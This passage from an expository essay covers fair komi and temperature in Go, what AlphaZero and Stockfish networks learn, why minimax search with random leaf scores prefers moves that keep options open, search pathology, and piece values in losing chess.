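KataGo's fair komi is therefore about 6.5 under Japanese rules and 7 under Chinese rules, where the usual 7.5 gives White a clear advantage. The Chinese row barely changes between 5.5 and 6.5 because the players divide 361 points, so the margin is almost always odd, and no odd number lies in that range.

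A larger board does not make the first move worth more. On a 5-by-5 board, Black can take all 25 points. In its small-board opening books, updated in February 2026, the KataGo project puts fair komi under Chinese-style rules at 9 points on a 7-by-7 board, 10 on 8-by-8 and 7 on 9-by-9. The project is fairly sure of the 7-by-7 figure and much less sure of its 9-by-9 analysis. From 9-by-9 to the full board, lightvector's estimates stay near 6 or 7. The importance of half a point does change with board size. On the 9-by-9 board under Japanese rules, raising komi from 6 to 6.5 cuts Black's chances from 48 to 26 per cent.

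In *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, lightvector reasoned that passing the first move should lose 13 to 15 points, which is more than the komi. Black would become the second player and so would have to receive about 7 points instead of giving them.

### Temperature and sente

Late in a game of Go, the board often splits into regions where a move in one does not affect the others. Combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of such positions, gives each region a temperature. *Bounding Game Temperature Using Confusion Intervals* (2019) defines it using an imaginary penalty on every move. The temperature is the penalty at which neither player wants to move there any more.

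Suppose three regions are left, each of which one move by either player will settle. The table gives Black's points in each.

| Region | If Black plays first | If White plays first | Average | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With a penalty of 3 per move, Black ends with 6 − 3 = 3 after moving in region A, or 0 + 3 = 3 if White moves there instead. Neither player gains by moving, so the temperature is 3, half the difference between the unpenalized outcomes of 6 and 0.

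The averages add up to 8. If Black moves first and both players always take the hottest region, Black gets 6 in A, 1 in B and 3 in C, for a total of 10. If White moves first, Black gets 0 + 5 + 1 = 6. Moving first is therefore worth 2 points to either player, relative to the average of 8. This equals the temperatures alternately added and subtracted, 3 − 2 + 1. If Black starts in B instead, White takes A and Black ends with 8.

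When there are many regions and the temperatures fall evenly, the alternating sum is about half the highest temperature. If the opening behaves this way, a komi of 7 implies that the first move gains about 14 points, in line with lightvector's estimate. For the same reason, the side-to-move bonus in chess is half of what a move gains.

Taking the hottest region works when one move settles each region, as here, but *Degrees are Useless in SNORT When Measuring Temperature* (2024) notes that the best move is sometimes elsewhere.

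A player can make some moves without losing the turn. Suppose that in a fourth region Black gets 2 points if White plays first. If Black plays first, Black threatens to make 20 points but gets only 3 if White answers. The choice between 20 and 3 has a temperature of 8.5, well above the other regions, so White answers and it is Black's turn again. Go players call such a move sente, and they also say that a player who is free to choose where to play next has sente. Because Black can make this exchange at almost any time, both players already count the region as 3 points for Black. White can prevent the exchange by playing there first, which gains 1 point but gives up the turn.

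### The pass as an option

Moving in a region can also be a loss for either player. *Temperatures of Robin Hood* (2025) calls a game hot if its temperature is above zero and cold if it is below. *Combinatorial Game Theory, Well-Tempered Scoring Games, and a Knot Game* (2011) considers a position in which Black would have 0 points after moving and 4 after White moved. It argues that in Go such a value cannot still be left to play for, because players may pass. Both would leave the region alone, and it would be scored as it stood.

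Chess players cannot pass. If they could, null-move pruning's assumption would hold in every position, because passing would be one of the moves they choose from. It fails in zugzwang only because the rules forbid passing. In the endgame with the pawn on c7, Black would draw if the king could stay on c8, but its only legal move gives up control of d7, and the white king moves there.

A spare pawn move can serve as a pass, which chess does not allow. If we add a white pawn on h5 and a black one on h7, Black can answer the push of White's other pawn to c7 with h6. The two h-pawns are now blocked, it is White's turn, and the game is a draw. Such a pawn move usually adds almost nothing to Black's chances, but here it saves half a point. Some very one-sided endings can also be won only because the defender must move. For example, a king and rook can force mate against a lone king only because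 the defender, who would rather stay put, has to step towards the edge of the board.

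## What networks trained on results learn to value

People chose the terms in the hand-written evaluations and played the master games that seemed to support them, so mobility, material and space could be habits of human players that programmers copied. One way to check is to train a program only on the results of its own chess games. If it also learns to value these quantities, the reason probably lies in the game itself.

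### How AlphaZero trains

AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns two things: a probability for each move, and an estimate v, between −1 and +1, of the result for the player to move. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, write the quantity that training minimises as

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

In the first term, z is the result of the game. If the network gives +0.2 to a position that the player went on to win, the term is 0.64, and at +0.6 it would be 0.16. In the second term, p is the network's move probabilities and π is the share of search visits each move received, so training moves the network's probabilities towards the results of the search. The third term keeps the parameters θ small. The formula has no term for pieces, squares or the number of legal moves.

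*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) follows this training over a million steps. Each step used 4,096 positions from the latest million that AlphaZero had reached in play against itself, with at most 30 from any one game. The updated network took over the self-play after every thousand steps, so the games were close to random at first and improved as the network did.

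### Looking for human concepts inside the network

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any rule that assigns a number to a position. They wrote 116 of their own, such as whether the player to move has both bishops, and added the parts of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, including its mobility score.

To find out whether the network represented a concept, the researchers recorded its activations, the numbers that each of its 20 layers produces, on 100,000 positions from human games. They then fitted a probe, a linear formula that predicts the concept from one layer's activations, and tested it on 30,000 other positions. Fitting a probe does not change the network. For concepts with a range of values, the score is r², the share of the variation that the probe predicts, so 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

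Some concepts are easy to calculate from the board, so a probe might find them in any network. The study therefore ran the same probes on the raw input and on the untrained network, where many of them scored low. For many concepts, the score stayed low until about 32,000 steps, roughly 3 per cent of the way through training. After that, it rose quickly over about the first ten layers and levelled off in later layers.

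In 12 of the positions where the probe missed Stockfish 8's total score by the most, it favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 Black was about to lose a queen in an exchange. Stockfish plays exchanges out before it evaluates a position, so its formula doesn't need to allow for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the loss. The network probably represents something closer to the material that will be left after the exchange than to the material on the board.

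### Which concepts move the estimate

A concept can be present in a network without affecting its output v, so McGrath and colleagues also modelled v directly. They fitted v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b), where each c is a concept's value, each w its weight and b a constant. The tanh function keeps the total between −1 and +1.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" first predicted the network's evaluation of a position using only the differences in the number of each type of piece. If the fit gave a pawn a weight of 0.1 and a rook 0.5, it would predict an evaluation of tanh(0.5), or 0.46, for a player who was a rook up, and the rook would be worth five pawns. The fitted weights, measured in pawns, settled close to the conventional piece values after 128,000 training steps, although nobody had given AlphaZero any piece values.

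They then replaced the piece counts with six of Stockfish 8's terms and divided each term by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable.

| Training steps | Weights in the fit to AlphaZero's estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | None distinguishable from zero |
| 2,000 | Material and space distinguishable from zero |
| Past 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility distinguishable from zero |
| 32,000 and later | King safety, threats and mobility grow substantially; imbalance, a bonus for combinations such as two bishops, gets a small weight that soon vanishes |

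AlphaZero's estimate of a position starts to rise with mobility later in training than it does with material. This order makes sense if the early games are nearly random, because an extra queen helps even a player who moves at random, while extra squares for a knight help only a player who can use them.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, judged games between versions from different stages of training before he had seen these results. The 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version in all 100 games, which he attributed to the earlier version's crude handling of material. The 64,000-step version won 79 games against the 32,000-step version, drew 20 and lost 1. He thought the main difference was king safety, because the weaker version underestimated attacks for which its opponent had sacrificed material.

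The training runs produced the same piece values but not the same openings. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, many grandmasters consider 3…Nf6 and 3…a6 equally good. Two of four runs ended with about 90 per cent of the probability on 3…Nf6, and the other two with over 85 per cent on 3…a6. This is roughly what one would expect if material is useful because of the rules of chess. Separate runs reach the same values where the game leaves little choice, and differ where two moves are about equally good.

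AlphaZero began training with even probabilities across all 20 first moves and narrowed its choices as it learned, while recorded human play overwhelmingly favored 1. e4 at first and became more varied over the centuries. This difference makes it less likely that the piece values AlphaZero shares with human players come from a similar history of learning.

### Stockfish's network

Stockfish's network is a weaker test of independent discovery because its first version, as Maharaj and colleagues explain, learned to predict what the hand-written evaluation would return after a moderately deep search. One would therefore expect to find human terms in it, and the terms that lost weight are more interesting.

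Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, compared the two evaluations in Stockfish 14.1 on 100,000 positions. For each evaluation, they measured how much every hand-written term contributed to a linear prediction of the score. They used the Shapley value, which is the average gain in r² from adding a term to the possible combinations of the other terms. The table shows seven of the thirteen terms, with the last column calculated from their figures.

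| Term | Hand-written evaluation | Network | Share of the network's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 | 55% |
| Winnable (lowers the score in endings that are hard to win) | 0.147 | 0.187 | 25% |
| Passed pawns (no enemy pawn can stop them) | 0.045 | 0.055 | 7% |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 | 5% |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 | 3% |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 | 3% |
| Space | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.3% |

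The thirteen contributions add up to 1 for the hand-written evaluation, as they should, and to about 0.75 for the network. According to the paper's text, the terms explain less than half of the variation in the network's scores, which does not fit the table. On either figure, at least a quarter of what the network calculates lies outside these terms.

Mobility's 3 per cent is close to the 3.5 per cent it had in the hand-written evaluation. Programmers valued the term highly, but its percentage is small because positions differ far more in material than in mobility, and because a piece's fixed value already includes the moves it normally has.

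King safety lost most of its weight, but the network still evaluates attacks on the king. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the hand-written evaluation and the network disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. The hand-written evaluation often overrated a rook or queen that could attack the king at once, and the network was more realistic. The network also recognised forks and coming promotions without any search. Pálsson and Björnsson concluded that it had found a better way to judge king safety than the programmers' formula. A probe could predict space hardly any better from the network's first hidden layer than from the raw input.

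### The end of the hand-written evaluation

Stockfish 12 came out with the network on 2 September 2020. According to *Stockfish NNUE*, the network roughly halved search speed but still made the engine at least 80 Elo stronger. The developers froze the hand-written evaluation but kept it for five releases, hoping it would suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search. According to the note for the change *Remove classical evaluation*, it did neither. When the developers removed it, the old code made up about a quarter of the program and was used only to score positions so lopsided in material that speed mattered more than accuracy.

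Deleting the hand-written evaluation lowered Stockfish's rating by about 2 Elo points in each of three tests of 100,000 games. The old evaluation had trailed the network by 250 points, but that figure describes an engine that uses the hand-written terms for every position. The Lichess post dates the deletion to August 2023, but it took place in July, since NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) lists a later clean-up on 13 July. Stockfish 16.1 used a second, smaller network for the lopsided positions, and version 19 has since removed that network.

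People still choose some of the network's inputs. Stockfish 18 added inputs that mark which pieces are under attack, and Stockfish 19 added others for pairs of pawns. Training determines what these are worth. The network now learns to copy evaluations from Leela, which learned from its own games, so Stockfish's network learns from results indirectly.

Stockfish was already far stronger than human players before it had a network. Its developers estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core processor, would be level with the human world champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. Versions 18 and 19 each gained up to about 45 Elo points on their predecessor. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish beat the engine Reckless 59–41 in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, held between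 January and April 2026, for its twelfth season title in a row. The two engines are closer on some rating lists. In Chess960, where the pieces on the back rank start in a shuffled order, Banks (2026), *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 and Reckless at 4101, which is within the margin of error. Testing of version 19 had only just begun when the list was published.

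### Present in the network or used by it

A probe shows that a network contains certain information, but the network may contain it for several reasons. AlphaZero's network has to predict moves, so it needs to track where the pieces can go, whether or not having more moves raises its estimate of the result. A network can also contain information that has little effect on this estimate. For example, probes could read imbalance from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one, and it had almost no weight in the estimate.

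The fit to v is better evidence because it concerns the output, but Turing's objection to Slater applies here too. If well-placed pieces tend to have more moves, and the network rewards good placement for other reasons, the fit will still give weight to mobility. McGrath and colleagues say methods like theirs show correlation, not causation.

Showing that a network uses a concept requires interfering with the network. Several researchers have done this with Leela. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) examined a version of Leela's policy network, the part that proposes moves, with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It used activation patching, which copies activations from a run on a slightly altered position into a run on the original to see whether the output changes. If it does, the network was using the information in those activations.

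*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) calculates how much each of Stockfish 8's evaluation terms would change on average if Leela chose moves with the probabilities implied by a given layer. A layer that gave 60 per cent to a move adding 3 units of mobility and 40 per cent to one removing 2 would favour mobility by 1 unit. The study also pushes activations in the direction that represents a concept and compares the effect with that of random pushes. Its main conclusion is that learned move preferences can override the network's look-ahead, so a network may calculate something useful and still choose a move on other grounds.

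Performance outside the training conditions is another clue to what a network has learned. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) probed a 270-million-parameter network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but struggles at Chess960. Material and mobility presumably matter as much in Chess960, so whatever the network has learned about them is not enough for it to play well without familiar openings.

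### Concepts that people did not list

Probes can find only the concepts researchers think to test. In AlphaZero, most probe scores stopped rising around the tenth of 20 layers, which McGrath and colleagues took as a sign that the later layers were choosing moves or calculating things they had not tested for. When they broke the activations into recurring patterns without choosing concepts in advance, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

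Other researchers first find features in the network and then look for descriptions of them. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) used a second network to separate Leela's activations into features, and linked some of them to the safety of a piece or threats from a rook. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) checks its descriptions with rules that a computer can apply to the board, measuring how often a feature is active when the rule holds and how often the rule holds when the feature is active. This is a stricter test, but a person still has to think of each description.

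In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack, without starting from a human list. They kept only candidates that they could teach to another AI program and that were new compared with human games. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, studied positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four became better at solving similar positions. Four players are too few to estimate the size of the gain reliably, but the result suggests that AlphaZero's evaluation contains useful quantities that were never among Stockfish's terms and that a list of mobility, material and space would miss.

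## Why search prefers open options even with random scores

AlphaZero's network learned to value material and mobility from the results of its own games. In *Random Evaluations in Chess*, Beal and Smith (1994) tested a program without even that source of knowledge. They replaced its evaluation function with a random number generator, so a leaf's score had nothing to do with the position. The program still searched the game tree and passed the scores up by minimax, a method researchers now call random minimaxing. At a depth of one ply it played at random, but its play rapidly became stronger as the depth increased.

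A deeper search also finds more checkmates, which could explain the improvement even if the random scores contributed nothing. Beal and Smith controlled for this. According to Levene and Fenner, the program that searched less deeply could still recognise finished games as far ahead as its opponent could. Gerd Isenberg, summarising the paper in the TalkChess thread *random evaluation perturbation factor*, adds that the opponent searched to equal depth, with every unfinished leaf scored zero, and then moved at random. Both sides could therefore find the same mates. The player with random leaf scores still won clearly, and by more as the depth increased.

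### The best of many random numbers

Suppose each leaf's score is independently and equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If White can choose among n leaves, minimax gives the position the highest of the n scores. All n scores fall below x with probability x^n, so the highest exceeds x with probability 1 − x^n. Integrating this over x from 0 to 1 gives an average highest score of n/(n + 1). When Black chooses, minimax takes the lowest score, which by symmetry averages 1/(n + 1).

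| Number of moves | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score if White chooses | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Average score if Black chooses | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Even when leaf scores are random, a position scores higher on average for the player to move if that player has more moves. The first few extra moves add the most, as they did in Stockfish's hand-written mobility tables.

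Now suppose White has two moves. After move A Black has 2 replies, and after move B Black has 4. A one-ply search gives each move a single random score, so White plays A half the time. A two-ply search scores all six leaves, and Black picks the lowest score available after White's move. If the lowest of all six is under B, B scores lower than A and White plays A. Four of the six leaves are under B, so this happens with probability 2/3. In general, if A allows a replies and B allows b, White plays A with probability b/(a + b).

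In most chess positions this preference is slight. After 1. e4 e5, Black has 26 replies to 2. Qh5 and 29 to 2. Nf3, so a two-ply random search choosing between only these two moves would play 2. Qh5 29 times in 55, or 53 per cent of the time. The preference is stronger for checks, because they leave so few replies. If White has 29 quiet moves that each allow 30 replies and one check that allows 3, the search plays the check 68 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a one-ply search.

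With each additional ply, the number of moves available to one of the players affects the score again. Suppose that after move A Black always has two moves and White always has three, while after move B Black always has three and White two. The chance that White's search picks A then rises with depth.

| Depth of search | 1 ply | 2 plies | 3 plies | 4 plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of playing A | 50% | 60% | 75% | 87% |

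Replying to a reader's question about the paper, Beal (1994) wrote in *An Answer* that the random scores respond to the number of available moves at every depth of the tree. An evaluation that counts legal moves measures mobility only at the leaves. He guessed that random numbers might even do better than a count at the leaves in very deep searches. He also thought the result mattered for machine learning, because a program with no knowledge of a new game could start to improve in positions far from any final result.

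This arithmetic also applies outside chess. A preference for open options appears whenever a procedure compares the best scores from sets of different sizes, even if the scores are meaningless. Alexander Turner and colleagues use a related counting argument over random goals in their power-seeking theorems.

### The domination theorem

Levene and Fenner worked out how far this holds in deeper trees. In *A partial analysis of minimaxing game trees with random leaf values* (1995), they first showed that the fewer replies a move allows, the more likely a two-ply search is to choose it. Their later paper covers any depth, on the simplifying assumption that after a given first move all positions at the same depth have the same number of continuations.

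One move by White dominates another if, at every later turn within the search, it gives White at least as many choices and Black at most as many. Random minimaxing is then at least as likely to choose the dominating move as the other, and more likely if the numbers of choices differ at any of those turns (the domination theorem).

With White to move, a position scores no more than a given score s only if all m of White's moves do. If each does so independently with probability p, the probability is p^m, which falls as m grows. With Black to move, the position scores more than s only if all q of Black's replies do, and that becomes less likely as q grows. So extra White moves make high scores more likely, and extra Black moves make them less likely. Search combines scores by taking maxima and minima, so raising a score deeper in the tree never lowers one above it. Each improvement therefore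 carries through to the first move.

In Levene and Fenner's example, the search is three plies deep and each leaf scores 1 or 2 with equal probability. Move a gives Black 2 replies and White 3 moves after each, while move b gives Black 3 replies and White 2 moves after each. Both moves lead to six leaves, but a dominates b.

1. After a, White's best leaf under any reply scores 2 unless all three score 1, so it scores 2 with probability 7/8. Move a is worth 2 only if this holds under both replies, with probability (7/8)² = 49/64.
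2. After b, White's best leaf under any reply scores 2 with probability 3/4. Move b is worth 2 only if this holds under all three replies, with probability (3/4)³ = 27/64.
3. Move a is among the best moves unless it scores 1 and b scores 2. The chance of that is 15/64 × 27/64, so a is among the best with probability 3691/4096, about 0.90.
4. Move b is among the best unless it scores 1 and a scores 2, which leaves a probability of 2283/4096, about 0.56.

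The two probabilities add up to more than 1 because a tie counts for both moves. If the program broke ties with a coin flip, it would play move a 67 per cent of the time. With a finer scale of scores, where ties are rare, it would play move a about 75 per cent of the time.

The theorem describes which move the search will choose, but not whether that move is good. Levene and Fenner need their mobility assumption to conclude that the dominating move is also the better one. Beal and Smith's result therefore has two causes. Minimax would produce a preference for options in any game where some moves leave more choices than others. In chess this preference wins games because mobility usually helps the player who has it, and nobody had to program that in. One of the propositions attached to Beal's doctoral thesis, *The nature of minimax search* (1999), is "Any plan is better than no plan", which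 he glossed as the claim that minimax on any numbers beats random play. That claim can be true only in games where having options is an advantage.

Even in such games, deeper search does not always help. A move that dominates another in the first three plies may no longer do so in the fifth. Levene and Fenner needed a stronger assumption to prove that depth improves the odds of good moves over bad ones. Their proof assumes that every move is either good or bad, and that far down the tree the good moves still leave White sufficiently more choices, and Black sufficiently fewer, than the bad ones do. It also requires the search to deepen by at least two plies and the scale of scores to be fine enough.

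### Moves that open the game for both sides

Often one of two moves gives both players more choices, so neither dominates. Levene and Fenner's second example changes the first so that move b allows Black only one reply, after which White has two moves. Move a gives both players more choice than b. The search's preference then depends on how many different scores the random number generator can produce.

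| Possible scores | Chance that a is among the best | Chance that b is among the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 211/256 (0.82) | 207/256 (0.81) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4562/6561 (0.70) | 4802/6561 (0.73) |

With three or more possible scores, the search is always more likely to play b. On a continuous scale, it would play b 55 per cent of the time. Nobody has found a general measure of mobility that predicts the choice in such cases.

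If every position in the tree has the same number of moves, a search of any depth with random scores is equally likely to choose any first move, so it plays no better than a random player.

In a third, intermediate case, every later position has 2 continuations for either player after a narrow move, and 4 after a wide move. *The phenomenon of decision oscillation* (Levene and Fenner, 2023) showed that the preferred move in such trees can change each time the search deepens by a ply. With two plies, the search plays the narrow move two times in three, because it gives Black fewer replies to choose from. With three plies, White chooses last, and the search plays the wide move 61 per cent of the time. With four plies, it plays the narrow move more often again. The player who moves last picks directly from the random scores, so that player benefits from a wide tree.

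The direction of this preference therefore depends partly on the depth at which the search stops. It persists from one depth to the next only when one side has more choices than the other.

### Mates, mobility and the range of scores

Programmers have argued about how much of the playing strength of an engine with random scores comes from mobility. In the 2010 TalkChess thread *Questions for the Stockfish team*, Robert Hyatt reported that his engine Crafty would not play below about 1800 Elo, the level of a good club player, even at its weakest setting. At that setting, random numbers made up all or nearly all of the evaluation. Hyatt had expected Crafty to be far weaker. Its search still recognised mates and draws.

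Daniel Shawul tried the same thing with his engine Scorpio, changing only the evaluation, and posted in that thread that it scored 4 points in 300 games against the small engine TSCP. He thought that any strength in such a program came from finding mates, and that scoring every leaf zero would work better because the search could then go deeper. The results may differ because Hyatt had switched off null-move pruning and similar shortcuts, which make little sense when the scores are random. Another contributor, Álvaro Begué, asked for a match between random scores and zeros as the decisive test, but Shawul put it off. Beal and Smith had in effect run that match sixteen years earlier, so their experiment is better evidence on this point than any of the forum's tests.

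Hyatt's attempts to weaken Crafty also tested the explanation. If the effect comes from taking the best of many draws, it should disappear when the generator has too few different numbers. With 100 possible scores, a player with 10 moves has a 10 per cent chance of getting the highest one, and a player with 30 moves has a 26 per cent chance. With only five possible scores, the chances are 89 and 99.9 per cent, so both players usually get the highest score and the extra moves give little advantage. Hyatt found no loss of strength with 32 different scores, a noticeable loss somewhere around 20, and "horrible" play with scores from 0 to 4. Slowing the program so that it searched less deeply also weakened it, and he noted that the effect does not work at one ply.

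A smaller test, *Random number mobility scores* (Guest, 2008), compared random numbers with real mobility counts. An anonymous programmer ran several versions of a simple engine on the Bratko-Kopec test, a set of 24 positions with known best moves, for two minutes each.

| Evaluation | Score out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Material only | 8 |
| Material and random numbers | 11 |
| Material and a count of legal moves | 10 |
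| Material and a faster count of legal moves | 9.25 |
| Random numbers only | 5 |
| Count of legal moves only | 6 |
| Faster count of legal moves only | 3.5 |

Random numbers did about as well as actual mobility counts, whether or not the engine also counted material. They also took almost no time to generate, which left more time for search. But each figure comes from a single run on 24 positions, and another set of random numbers could easily have changed the order. Mobility achieved little alone, since an engine that counted only material did better than any version that ignored material.

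### Random playouts in Go

Beal expected the effect in nearly all games that people like to play, but he saw a difficulty with Go. In Go, both players have nearly the same number of legal moves, and that number falls steadily whoever is winning, so random leaf scores would give little indication of who was ahead. He suggested adding the number of captured stones to the random score, but he had not tried it.

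Go programmers later made progress with a different use of randomness. *The Expected-Outcome Model of Two-Player Games* (Abramson, 1987) had proposed that the value of a position is the average result of the game if both sides play at random from there on. The random playouts of Monte Carlo search estimate this average. Beal and Smith's program assumes good play and assigns random scores, whereas a playout uses random moves but is scored by the true result under the rules, so it contains information about the game that a random leaf score does not.

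The two methods also treat options differently. Suppose White is to move and has 2 moves in one position and 10 in another, and in each position one move wins and the rest lose. A search to the end of the game scores both positions as wins. Random playouts give White 50 per cent in the first and 10 per cent in the second, because they average over the moves. With random leaf scores, the search takes the highest score among the moves, which would average 0.67 in the first position and 0.91 in the second, so it favours the position with more moves regardless of how many of them win.

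Playouts can still favour flexible positions in Go, because random moves rarely capture a group with many liberties but can capture a group with one liberty at any time. The average result therefore reflects how safe the groups are, even without a rule about liberties. When the program compares several moves using averages from a few playouts each, some of the differences are luck, and the highest average tends to be too high, just like the highest of many random scores. This error shrinks as playouts accumulate.

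### Search pathology

Beal and Smith's result is more surprising because early mathematical models had predicted that deeper search would do harm even with a sensible evaluation. In one of Beal's own models, reprinted in his thesis, every position has the same number of moves, every leaf is a win or a loss, and the evaluation is occasionally wrong, with each error independent of the rest. Backing scores up by one ply then multiplies the error rate by 1.24 if each position has 2 moves, 1.97 if it has 10, and 2.82 if it has 40.

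Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found the same behaviour, which he called pathology, in a playable game invented by Judea Pearl. The board is a grid whose squares each hold a 1 or a 0 at random. Players take turns cutting the remaining board in half and discarding one half, until a single square decides the winner. Counting the 1s is a reasonable evaluation, and it becomes much more accurate as the game nears its end. Yet the longer the game, the more often searching deeper led to a worse choice of move, unless the search came close to the final square.

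This is consistent with the chess experiment, because every position in the two-way version of Pearl's game has exactly two moves, so the search has no differences in mobility to detect. Levene and Fenner suspect that such uniform trees are one cause of pathology, and cite work in which the pathology disappeared once the number of moves varied between positions.

Another cause Beal found was that his model scattered wins and losses at random across each level of the tree. In real games, the positions a player can reach in one move from the same position tend to share the same result. He checked this in the ending of king and pawn against king, where computers have worked out the result of every position. For pawns on the edge of the board, all the positions reachable in one move had the same result in 17,773 of 20,643 cases, compared with about 5,000 if the results had been scattered at random.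 When Beal added this clustering to his model, a moderate amount was enough for deeper search to reduce errors, and the ending had much more than that.

Later studies, reviewed in Levene and Fenner's 2023 paper, distinguish between scoring positions accurately and choosing good moves. In one, Sadikov and colleagues added errors to the evaluation of the king and rook against king endgame. Deeper search led to better moves without making the scores more accurate, because the remaining error affected all the moves about equally. Random minimaxing is an extreme case, since its scores are unrelated to who is winning and it still chooses better moves than chance.

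### How independent scores exaggerate the effect

In *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2025) criticize the independence of leaf values in the standard model for comparing search algorithms, which draws every leaf from the same distribution. If there are only finitely many possible values, the value at the top of a deep tree is almost always the same number, so the games become trivial. In a real game, a winning position should have many wins below it. They propose building trees from the top instead, so that one continuation has the same value as its parent and the others cannot have values that would change it.

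Their criticism concerns how the speed of algorithms is measured and does not directly affect Beal and Smith's result. Beal and Smith searched real chess positions with real legal moves, and they used independent scores because the experiment needed scores that contained no knowledge. The collapse they describe also helps explain the preference for open options. Nau's figures imply that on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, a very deep random search in which White moves last settles near 0.92 if every position has 30 moves, and near 0.93 if every position has 40. The search results hardly vary around these values, so a small difference in the number of moves decides the choice almost every time, provided that the scale is fine enough to register it.

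The criticism matters more for ordinary engines than for random scores. An ordinary engine usually gives neighbouring leaves similar scores, because the positions share most of their pieces. Suppose that nine tenths of a leaf's score is common to all the leaves under a position and only one tenth varies at random. Choosing among many leaves instead of one then adds at most 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most 0.5 when the whole score is random. If an evaluation were perfect and all 30 of White's moves lost, having 30 would be no better than having one. The preference for options that comes from the search alone is therefore strongest when the evaluation is poor. In a strong engine, most of the value of mobility has to come from chess knowledge in the evaluation or from lines in which an extra move changes the result.

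## Other rules and reversed aims

Every engine described so far plays to win. Testing convergence across goals requires changing the goal while keeping the same board. People discussing instrumental convergence online sometimes propose "suicide chess", in which a player wants to lose, as such a test. They argue that the first half of the game still looks like ordinary chess, because a player needs a dominant position before forcing the opponent to do anything.

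These discussions tend to confuse losing chess (also called antichess), in which players try to get rid of all their pieces, with selfmate chess, in which players try to force the opponent to checkmate them. The claim is false for losing chess and only partly convincing for selfmate chess.

### Losing chess

Losing chess keeps the ordinary board, starting position and piece moves. According to the book chapter *Antichess*, a player who can capture must do so, the king can be captured like any other piece, a pawn may promote to a king, and players may not castle. A player with no legal move wins, whether they have no pieces left or their remaining pieces are blocked.

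In 2016 the mathematician Mark Watkins announced, in *Losing Chess*, a proof covering about 860 million positions that 1. e3 wins for White against every reply. According to his project page, also called *Losing Chess*, a reader found an error in the endgame tables in 2019 that affected about 40 positions, and Watkins then issued a corrected proof.

The proof and related work show that normal-looking play does badly. Watkins lists twelve first moves that lose for White, and the project page adds a thirteenth. They include 1. e4, 1. d4 and 1. Nf3, three of the four most popular first moves in ordinary chess. The fourth, 1. c4, is on neither list. Black's natural replies to 1. e3 also do badly. *Watkins's Longest Games* shows Black lasting at most 17 moves after 1...d5 or 1...d6 and 25 after 1...e5, but 123 after 1...g5. Odd replies don't always lead to long games, though, since Black lasts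 only 18 moves after 1...Na6.

Compulsory capture explains much of this. Pav (2025), in *Inferring Piece Value in Chess and Chess Variants*, calls 1. d3 an easy win for Black. The move opens a diagonal for White's bishop, so after 1...g5 the bishop has to take the pawn. If Black then plays 2...Bg7, the bishop has to take the e7 pawn too, which leaves White two pawns ahead after three moves.

A player who controls the opponent's captures can win from behind. The chess historian Edward Winter reproduces a correspondence game between R. Magari and P. Yearout from a 1989–1992 event. After ten moves Black was closer to losing everything, with eight pieces and pawns left to White's twelve. White then offered one on every turn, Black had to take it each time, and White gave away its last one on move 22 and won. Forced play of this kind is common in Watkins's proof, where Black has only one legal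 move in about 87 per cent of the unfinished positions with Black to move. His search method raises that figure, because it favours lines that leave few replies to check.

Pav also estimated what pieces are worth in losing chess, using games that people played on Lichess. He took positions from the games, discarded those where the next move was a capture, and fitted the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + βₛ(s₁ − s₂) + βR(R₁ − R₂) + βQ(Q₁ − Q₂) + …

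Here p is the probability that White wins, s₁ and s₂ are the players' ratings, and R and Q count each side's rooks and queens. Similar terms cover the other pieces and whose turn it is. Including the ratings separates the effect of the pieces from that of the players' skill. The table gives the values in rating points, where an advantage of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

| | Losing chess, plies 10–19 | Plies 30–39 | Plies 60–69 | Plies 90–99 | Ordinary chess, whole game |
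|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | −33 | −42 | −97 | −81 | +68 |
| Knight | −38 | −31 | −82 | −101 | +195 |
| Bishop | −68 | −66 | +10 | +21 | +214 |
| Rook | −80 | −75 | +45 | +98 | +311 |
| Queen | −52 | −90 | −45 | −57 | +650 |
| King | −41 | +19 | −17 | −21 | – |
| Having the move | −33 | −95 | −40 | −10 | +3 |

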